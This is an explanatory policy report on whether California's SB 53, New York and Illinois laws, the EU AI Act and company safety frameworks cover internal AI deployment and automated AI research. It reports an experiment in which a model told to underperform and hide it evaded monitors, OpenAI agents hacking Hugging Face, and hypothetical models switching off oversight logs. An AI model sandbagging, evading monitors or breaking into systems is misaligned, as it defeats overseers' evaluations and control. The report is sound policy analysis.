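# Do existing frontier AI rules already cover internal deployment?

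## What does it mean to say that existing rules already cover internal deployment?

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually have their own staff use a new model before they offer it to anyone else. Programmers give it coding tasks, researchers have it run experiments, and some of its output is used to build its successor. Policy researchers call this internal deployment. It can last a few weeks, or the model's whole life if the company never releases it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public could try it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

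AI law mostly follows product law, in which a company's duties begin when it puts a product on the market. An internal model may never be put on the market. Pressure for rules on internal use grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, according to an August report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Members of Congress introduced bills that would require companies to report on models they use only in-house.

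The coverage claim is that existing laws, codes, company frameworks and liability rules already govern internal deployment, so new rules are unnecessary. The existing laws include California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, and anyone they injure can sue.

### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives the usual definition of internal deployment, which is making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words and contrasts it with development, the stage at which a tool exists but does not yet do any work.

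The word "exclusively" makes the definition too narrow. Companies often keep using a model in-house after releasing it, sometimes in a version with fewer safeguards than the one customers get, and that use still carries risks. California's statute uses the phrase "internal use" without this restriction. It is more useful to define internal deployment broadly, as the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

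A company that is training an unannounced model is developing it. When staff give the model problems in a sealed environment to find out what it can do, they are testing it. If they then connect it to the company's code repository, merge the code it writes, and let it launch training runs on the company's computing cluster, they have deployed it internally. No customer has used the model, but it now does the company's work and its mistakes have real effects. If the company later sells access through an app, that is public release, and the internal use will probably continue.

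In practice, the stages overlap. The training runs that this model launches are part of developing the next model. The engineers who watch it work also find its faults, which is a kind of testing. Kwon and Casper argue that a company can gradually go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, with no single moment that anyone would call deployment. This overlap matters legally because statutes often exempt research and testing. The company in the example could plausibly describe the same afternoon's work as either exempt research or regulated use.

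Kwon and Casper give two reasons to worry about in-house use, even though the users are employees and the company controls the premises. First, companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems can receive powers that no customer's chatbot has, such as write access to experimental code. Second, internal models don't produce the user reports, press coverage and outside research that released models generate even without their maker's cooperation. A regulator therefore learns only what the company tells it, unless there is a leak or an accident.

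### Automated AI research

Launching training runs is an example of automated AI research, which means using AI systems for AI research and development work such as writing code, running experiments, and designing new models. Automated AI research is only one use of an internal model. A model that drafts contracts for the company's legal department is also internally deployed. Pistillo distinguishes internal deployment from automated AI research because some legal provisions concern internal use in general and others concern only research.

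Most of the alarm is about models doing AI research. If models do a growing share of the work of building better models, each one could speed up work on the next. The end point is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all of the research and development without human involvement. IFP says automation could add to risk because dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner and people might have less oversight of the systems that produce them.

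Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. It estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and it set out its method that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the work without human involvement. To produce these estimates, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. These details come from a Chinese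 news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic's own model graded the company's work, and the result depends on how Anthropic divided that work into tasks. A large share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). IFP adds that independent benchmarks run by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities as of that month. Even on a skeptical reading, the jump since February is steep, and rules written in 2024 and 2025 now have to deal with it.

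### What the claim rests on

Four things support the claim that existing rules already cover internal deployment. One is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and its duties extend to internal use. New York's RAISE Act has very similar provisions.

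Another set of existing rules is the EU AI Act ("the Act") and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which model providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Act treats a provider's own use of an AI system as one way of putting it into service, and the Code lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

Several companies wrote their frameworks before any law required them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included thresholds for automated research in theirs. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had one for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher.

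Liability law backs up the other rules. A person harmed by a company's carelessness can generally sue for damages, even if the harm did not come from something the company sold. The California Legislature seems to have had this sort of duty in mind when it included a finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

### Who holds it, and who does not

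Nobody prominent seems to have argued for the whole coverage claim in one place. It combines narrower claims by different people, several of whom would not accept the conclusion.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) make the plainest claim that California's rules cover internal models, writing in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that a developer's framework "must also cover internal deployments". For Europe, the plainest claim is from Andrš (2026), who warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the scope of the EU AI Act. Pistillo works through four readings of the Act that would cover internal systems, but still calls the matter an open question. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy"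 could mean more than public or commercial release. Yet they open the same report by observing that governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

Other claims concern what companies already do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow, and that its catastrophic-risk standard amounts to a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised its fit with existing voluntary practices, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has explained how its safety work lines up with the Code. None of these claims means that the present rules are enough.

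The people who come closest to saying that existing rules already cover internal deployment are general skeptics of regulation. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to use existing laws by default, but he means laws on AI applications in particular industries, and a model that launches training runs is not much like those applications. His stronger point is that a law restricting recursive self-improvement would have to define whether it covers a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. He doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without settling such questions first. He thinks it would be more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors, but that would be a new rule. Reason Foundation's *California's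 AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope, but also warns that the regular summaries of internal risk the law requires could become a formality, which weakens any claim that those summaries show internal deployment is already covered.

The writers who have looked most closely at whether existing rules apply to internal deployment mostly do not conclude that those rules are enough. Most writers who want few new rules have not examined internal deployment.

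The most direct critics of this claim are Kwon and Casper. They accept that SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly address internal use and that the EU AI Act plausibly covers it. They object that key terms are undefined, that periodic assessments lag behind systems that change every week, and that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. They were writing in January 2026, when SB 53 had barely come into force and the European Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained that power on August 2, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Some of what Kwon and Casper say about enforcement therefore needs checking against developments since January, but their point about what regulators can see does not depend on the size of the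 fines.

Others reject the conclusion without disputing that current law has some effect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 a critical first step and adds that California will still need to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement. Singer and Phillips-Robins both worked on it, so two of the writers who best support the California part of the claim also think more law is needed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to copying SB 53 at the federal level, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that Congress could take years to update such a law, whereas California can amend its own far more easily. By October 2026 ARI was proposing that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms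 to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The same month, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, called for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as on public releases.

### Three tests

Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "cover". A lawyer may mean that a statute's wording includes internal models, while a critic means that someone would stop a dangerous use of one. It helps to ask three separate questions about each instrument.

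- Does the rule apply to a model that a company uses only internally?
- Can anyone outside the company enforce it? That takes a legal power to act, and also some way of learning that there is something to act on.
- Does it address automated AI research in particular, or only internal use in general?

A rule can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose the company in the earlier example has a voluntary safety policy that names automated research as a dangerous capability but requires a safety review only before public release. The policy addresses automated research, but it does not apply to the model now launching training runs, because the company has not released that model. No regulator could enforce the policy if the company broke it.

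The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper read this duty as arguably applying to a company that used its system only to automate its own research. But the bill's prohibition applies to deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The bill would therefore provide no means of enforcing the duty as long as the company kept the system to itself.

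SB 53 applies to internal use, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But IFP could not find any requirement in SB 53 or the RAISE Act that a company's framework disclose anything specific to automated research.

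## Which parts of SB 53 apply to models used only inside a company?

SB 53's transparency report requirement does not apply to models used only inside a company. A developer must publish the report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and the largest companies must add summaries of their risk assessments. Section 22757.11(e) of the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A company therefore does not have to publish a report for a model that only its employees use, even if thousands of them use it every day.

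Giving a third party access to a model doesn't count as deployment either, as long as the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An outside testing firm could work with a model for months before the public learned that it existed.

Four other provisions apply to internal use. Three of them bind only a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

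The revenue test leaves a gap for companies that sell nothing. Suppose a company raised several billion dollars from investors, trained a model above the computing threshold, and used it only for its own research. It would have no revenue, so unless an affiliate earned enough, none of the three duties would apply, even though its whole business was internal deployment. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, because that duty applies to every developer above the computing threshold. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to send the Legislature its first recommendations on updating these definitions, and it could raise the problem then.

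### The four provisions

Section 22757.12(a) requires a frontier AI framework for catastrophic risks, which are, roughly, foreseeable risks of mass casualties or a billion dollars in property damage. The framework must address ten topics, two of which concern internal use.

One part that applies is paragraph (a)(4), which requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". A company therefore has to look at its test results when a model moves from trial runs to regular in-house work, much as it would before a release. The company does not need outside approval, and the paragraph does not stop it from going ahead if the results are bad.

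Paragraph (a)(10) is broader. It requires the framework to cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. For example, a coding model might switch off the logs that record which training runs it has launched. The paragraph sets no minimum level of use, so it covers a model that only three people use if that use could create a catastrophic risk.

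Both paragraphs require the framework to explain the company's approach, but neither specifies what that approach should be, so it can be strict or lax.

The third provision, section 22757.12(d), requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates to OES in writing. On a literal reading, the provision sets a schedule for the summaries but not for the assessments themselves, so a company whose framework called for one assessment of internal use a year would have only that one to summarize.

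The last of the four is a small item in section 22757.13(a)(4). A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must note in the report whether the incident was associated with internal use. This item creates no new duty, but it makes it hard for a company to argue that the reporting rules exclude unreleased models.

Some of the law's general rules also apply to models used only inside a company. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft or tampering. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers all of a developer's frontier models, released or not. The claim that existing rules already cover internal deployment is therefore right about the scope of California's law, at least for large companies.

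### How the assessments became confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have let the public read the assessments. SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who argued in a June 2025 report that oversight should cover companies' internal testing and safety controls as well as what their models produce for outsiders. They also noted that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

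The version of SB 53 that lawmakers considered in July 2025 would have required a developer to publish on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The developer's safety protocol would have had to state, in days, how often it would publish these assessments. The developer could have redacted trade secrets and information whose release would threaten security.

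Amendments dated September 5 replaced publication with confidential summaries to OES. Six days later, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the new text and listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. It also listed the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and of the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

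Between July and September, the bill changed so that the public would no longer see the assessments and OES would get only summaries of them. But it also became stricter in some ways. Going by the committee's two descriptions, the September version added a review before extensive internal use and a requirement that incident reports mention internal use.

The committee still thought the summaries were valuable, reasoning that the most serious risks may appear well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models. There is also a fair case for confidentiality. An assessment of an unreleased model could reveal its capabilities to competitors and the weak points in its defenses to thieves, and a company may write more frankly to one agency than to the public. The July version partly addressed these concerns, though, by allowing redactions.

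Under the enacted law, OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Incident reports are exempt too, but CalMatters (2025) reported that they may go to the Legislature and the governor, possibly with redactions. Section 22757.13(e), which allows this, covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention the summaries. The law also requires OES to review incident reports but not the summaries, so a company could comply even if nobody at OES read the summaries it sent.

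OES accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries through an online portal, according to its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. As of August 2026, the page did not state how many of either OES had received. A company on the default schedule would have sent three summaries by the end of September, but outsiders cannot tell whether any company did, or which companies chose a different schedule.

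The first official report won't settle this, because OES doesn't have to report anything about the summaries, not even how many it received. From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

### Is the wording too loose?

Kwon and Casper object to undefined terms, including "extensively". They ask whether the word refers to how long or how heavily staff use a model, how closely the company has integrated it with other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. If two engineers use a model to plan every major training run, the company relies on it heavily despite the small volume of use. It relies little on a model that the whole staff uses to summarize meetings, even though the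 volume is large.

The word "extensively" appears only in paragraph (a)(4), on reviewing assessments as part of a decision. Kwon and Casper describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, but the framework's account of internal risks, the summaries for OES and the note in incident reports all concern internal use of any amount. A company that successfully argued that its use was not extensive would avoid that one review but still have to meet the other requirements.

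Courts also usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, so a company whose model writes most of its code would have trouble persuading a judge that it doesn't use the model extensively. A two-month trial by a single research team would be harder to classify. For cases like that, a company can define "extensively" in its own framework, where the public can at least see the definition.

The word "decision" in the same paragraph may be a bigger problem. The review is part of the decision to use a model extensively, but Kwon and Casper's account of how companies slide from experimenting with a model to relying on it implies that a company may never make that decision. Unless the framework names a point at which someone has to review the assessments, the company could move from light to heavy use without a review.

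Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to draw a clearer line. A law could base it on whether the company relies on the model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. Or a law could set a fixed limit, such as a total amount of computing power spent running the model. The first approach matches the danger better, but regulators would depend on companies to describe their own use honestly. The second is easier to check, but it could exempt a rarely used model with dangerous access while covering a harmless one that runs all day.

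### Who decides which changes count?

Another objection is that the developer decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. Paragraph (a)(6) requires the developer to describe in its framework how it makes this judgment, but the law sets no standard for it, so a developer could treat every change as minor.

The best defense of this arrangement is that the developer knows more about its model than a legislature does. Any definition of a substantial change that lawmakers wrote in 2025 might already be out of date. The developer must also publish its framework, so outsiders can criticize a weak test. If it materially modifies the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

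For internal models, however, this defense and, to some extent, the objection overlook the main problem, which is that a company owes no transparency report for a model it never makes available to a third party. The disclosures that paragraph (a)(6) refers to are the transparency reports that subdivision (c) requires on deployment, so the company could openly acknowledge that it had transformed the model and still not owe a report. The phrase "written updates, as appropriate" in section 22757.12(d) comes directly after the words about communicating a schedule, so it more naturally refers to updates to that schedule than to updates telling OES about large changes between summaries.

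What remains for an internal model is the timetable for summaries, together with whatever the company has promised to do in its framework.

### A model that changes every day

Kwon and Casper give an example of why a timetable may not be enough. A company assesses a system in January, then alters it daily throughout February with fine-tuning (further training on selected data), new tools and new workflows. By March the system may be very different, but the company has disclosed nothing because it regarded each change as minor.

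Suppose this is a coding model. In January it can write code but cannot run anything on the company's computing cluster, and the testers conclude that it could do little damage. In February, engineers fine-tune it every night on the company's own code. They let it edit the main code repository in the second week and launch training runs on the cluster in the third. If each night's fine-tuning raised its score on a programming test by 1%, 28 nights would raise it by about 32%. The testers' conclusion also depended partly on the model's lack of access to the cluster, and it now has that access.

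At the end of March, the company sends OES a summary of its January assessment. The summary could be entirely accurate but describe a model that is no longer in use. The company has not broken any rule unless its framework required a new assessment.

In SB 53's defense, reporting every three months is the most frequent fixed schedule in any of the frameworks Kwon and Casper compared. Quarterly summaries are poorly suited to catching a dangerous change in the week it happens, but SB 53 does not rely on them for that. The company has to follow its framework every day, including whatever it contains on managing internal risks. If something goes badly wrong, the 15-day deadline for incident reports applies. A careful company could also write a framework that required a new assessment whenever a model gained a permission such as access to the cluster. The February changes would then have led to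 a second assessment, and OES would have received a summary of it in March.

SB 53's weak point is that it has no rule on when to reassess a model that has changed, so the strength of this reply depends on what companies put in their frameworks. Shortening the interval between summaries would not help much by itself, because the company in the example could send OES the same January results every week.

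Kwon and Casper suggest that certain events should trigger new assessments, such as the appearance of a particular capability or the model's introduction into higher-stakes work. They also discuss continuous records of how a company modifies its systems, which regulators could inspect. Either approach would close the gap in the example, but both would take companies time, and the second would need officials or auditors with enough technical skill to understand the records.

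OES cannot make such changes itself, so the Legislature would have to act. Under the enacted text, OES can make rules only on which federal reporting rules a company may follow in place of California's. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had hacked another company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

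### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed laws modeled on California's. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three in force.

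The provisions on internal use are nearly the same in all three, including the undefined word "extensively". They differ mainly in how each state finds out what companies are doing.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
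| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour period can start as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

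Kwon and Casper point out that California has no register of the companies that SB 53 covers, so the state has to work out who they are. In New York, a large frontier developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement includes the company's owners, offices and contact people. It does not have to list the company's models, so the state will know which companies to ask about internal use but not which models to ask about.

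For internal deployment, New York's more important advantage may be its rulemaking power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can adopt rules to carry it out and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably define "extensively" or specify which changes to a model require an updated summary, without waiting for the legislature. It can also share internal-use summaries with other parts of government, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for its summaries.

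The RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It would not cover a model that a company built and used only in San Francisco, but it would probably apply if staff in a New York office also used that model.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The rest of the law takes effect in stages from January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The signed law also keeps the requirement that developers regularly send summaries on internal use to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety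 and transparency standards*, 2026).

The audits should cover internal use, because the auditor checks compliance with the whole section that contains the framework duties and the internal-use summaries. This is how the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reads in its engrossed form, the version that the state senate first passed. That version gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

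An auditor of this kind checks whether a company has complied and would not have to decide whether its models are safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But an auditor with access to internal records could find out that a company had put a model into heavy use without the required review, or had left an assessment out of its summaries. California and New York have no routine way of discovering either.

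## What do developers' own frameworks say about internal use and automated research?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that treats automated AI research as a dangerous capability, which is more than SB 53 requires. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are separate from the documents they published to comply with SB 53, and the law requires developers to follow only the compliance documents.

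The policies have the same basic design. A company lists capabilities that could lead to severe harm, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and commits to certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. How well a policy covers internal deployment depends largely on whether those safeguards start before staff use the model or only at release.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would accept as a sign of this either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step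 from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for that level. This commitment applies whether or not the company plans to release the model, while SB 53 never requires a company to halt development.

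The High threshold has much weaker consequences. OpenAI must apply its High standard of security controls during development, before internal use begins. These controls mainly protect a model from theft and tampering, and the policy's table of safeguards requires nothing at this level to stop the model itself from misbehaving while it does research. The rule for cybersecurity is stricter. If a model is rated High for hacking ability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) when staff use it on a large scale.

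Another part of the policy narrows this gap a little by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response whenever a model is rated High in any category, including self-improvement. OpenAI would have to assess the danger to write such a report, but the policy does not specify what safeguards should result. OpenAI describes High as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

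The online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold comes too late. If OpenAI's models improved at five times the 2024 pace for seven months, the company would make almost three years' worth of progress before it could confirm the speedup. The critique also objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months". A superhuman research agent might appear before the speedup, but the policy gives no test for recognizing one. The critique proposes that OpenAI stop once a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. The independent evaluator METR already measures models this way. Outsiders could check that limit more easily, although it measures what a model can do rather than the speed of a company's research.

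### How OpenAI tested its models

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model did not reach High capability for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases this conclusion on five evaluations. The one closest to everyday research used 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level OpenAI had chosen as a sign of High capability.

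In another evaluation, the model was given a single processor and had to reduce the time needed to train a small language model. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small task does not show that a model could design and run training at full scale. The other three evaluations involved optimizing code for OpenAI's own hardware, improving open-source models through further training, and machine learning competitions.

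None of these tests directly measures how much a model helps OpenAI's staff, which is what the threshold describes. A model could fail on a fifth of the bugs and still be as useful as a mid-career assistant. OpenAI's policy allows for this by treating test scores as evidence for an overall judgment, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself. The system card includes outside evaluations of Astra's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but its section on self-improvement contains only tests that OpenAI ran.

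The same document describes an experiment in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform on an in-house programming test, once used to measure self-improvement, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught none of these cases. A version of the company's regular monitor, which also sees the model's actions, caught about 2%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this behavior reliably. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But the result is another reason for caution, because a finding that a model is below a threshold is reliable only if the model was trying.

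OpenAI's assessment changed within eleven weeks. On November 17, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which rates the model High for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Under the 2025 policy, the new High rating for self-improvement added almost nothing to what OpenAI already had to do. The rating requires High security controls, but GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for biology also required them. The model was rated Critical for cybersecurity as well. OpenAI could release the model the same day it crossed the research threshold without breaking its own rules on research capability.

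### What made OpenAI slow down

OpenAI did tighten its rules on internal use in 2026, but it did so because of hacking. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also found early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (reinforcement learning is a late stage of training based on trial and reward). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

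OpenAI also began to monitor all of Astra's tool use. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. By September, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that a new Astra model must pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted use before the model is widely available to staff as a coding agent.

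These measures would also be useful for automated research, and they apply to Astra when it does research. But under OpenAI's policy, a model that was excellent at research but poor at hacking would not have triggered them.

The episode is also the best evidence of how OpenAI might treat a Critical rating for self-improvement, because the policy prescribes the same halt in both categories. OpenAI had written in the policy that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On August 7, it determined that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI had not yet updated the policy, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. Some Astra training that met new security requirements was continuing, while many other workloads remained paused. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

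OpenAI can fairly argue that it specified new safeguards in the meantime, as the policy requires. It also made real sacrifices without an order from any regulator. But a reader of the 2025 policy might have expected "halt further development" to mean a longer and more complete halt than what happened in August.

### Anthropic's new threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy had an entry-level researcher threshold and a higher threshold for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

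In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was a careful decision, because it gave the public much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

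Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Its research threshold covered AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant how fast capabilities advance.

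The difference is large, and a model could meet the productivity test without meeting the one Anthropic chose. Suppose a model lets every researcher write code and plan experiments twice as fast, but the company has no extra computing power to run those experiments. The researchers are twice as productive, but they still wait for the same cluster, so capabilities advance at less than double the old speed.

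Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. The larger change was to base the threshold on the pace of progress instead of the work of an entry-level researcher. There is a good argument for this, since the ability to do a junior employee's job is not dangerous in itself, while a sudden acceleration could leave a company unable to oversee its own models. But in less than two months, Anthropic went from a threshold that it could barely rule out to one that is easier to rule out. In August, it judged that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, which implied that its models were still below the new threshold. It would have been harder to judge whether they were below the old one, given how much of the company's research Claude was leading by then.

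The rewrite also changed Anthropic's commitments on pausing and reporting. The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Any company already has that freedom, so this statement does not substitute for a commitment. However, the new policy requires regular Risk Reports on all of Anthropic's deployed models, so some of its public analysis no longer depends on a model crossing a threshold. These reports remain central to the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

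### Google DeepMind's reviews before internal use

Google DeepMind has made the most explicit link between research capability and safeguards on internal use. It usually reviews a "safety case", a detailed analysis of how it has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level, before launching a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was extending these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its advanced capability levels for machine learning research. It reasoned that such models could pose risks in-house because developers were likely to use them in AI development.

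The words "large-scale" and "advanced" limit this commitment. A small team's use of a model might not count as large-scale, even if the company's research relied heavily on it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version 3.1, April 2026) now covers machine learning research and misalignment in one section, with security and deployment measures for both. That section also tracks a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. Covering research and misalignment together makes sense, because a misaligned model used for AI research would have unusually good opportunities to sabotage the next model or the safeguards around it.

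The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, partly because of a higher security standard. But it calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Even when a safety case is rigorous, the company that wants to use the model decides whether the case is good enough.

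### Promises outside the compliance document

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the EU's Code. The two OpenAI documents treat automated research very differently.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, which can go beyond the law | Compliance with SB 53 and the Code |
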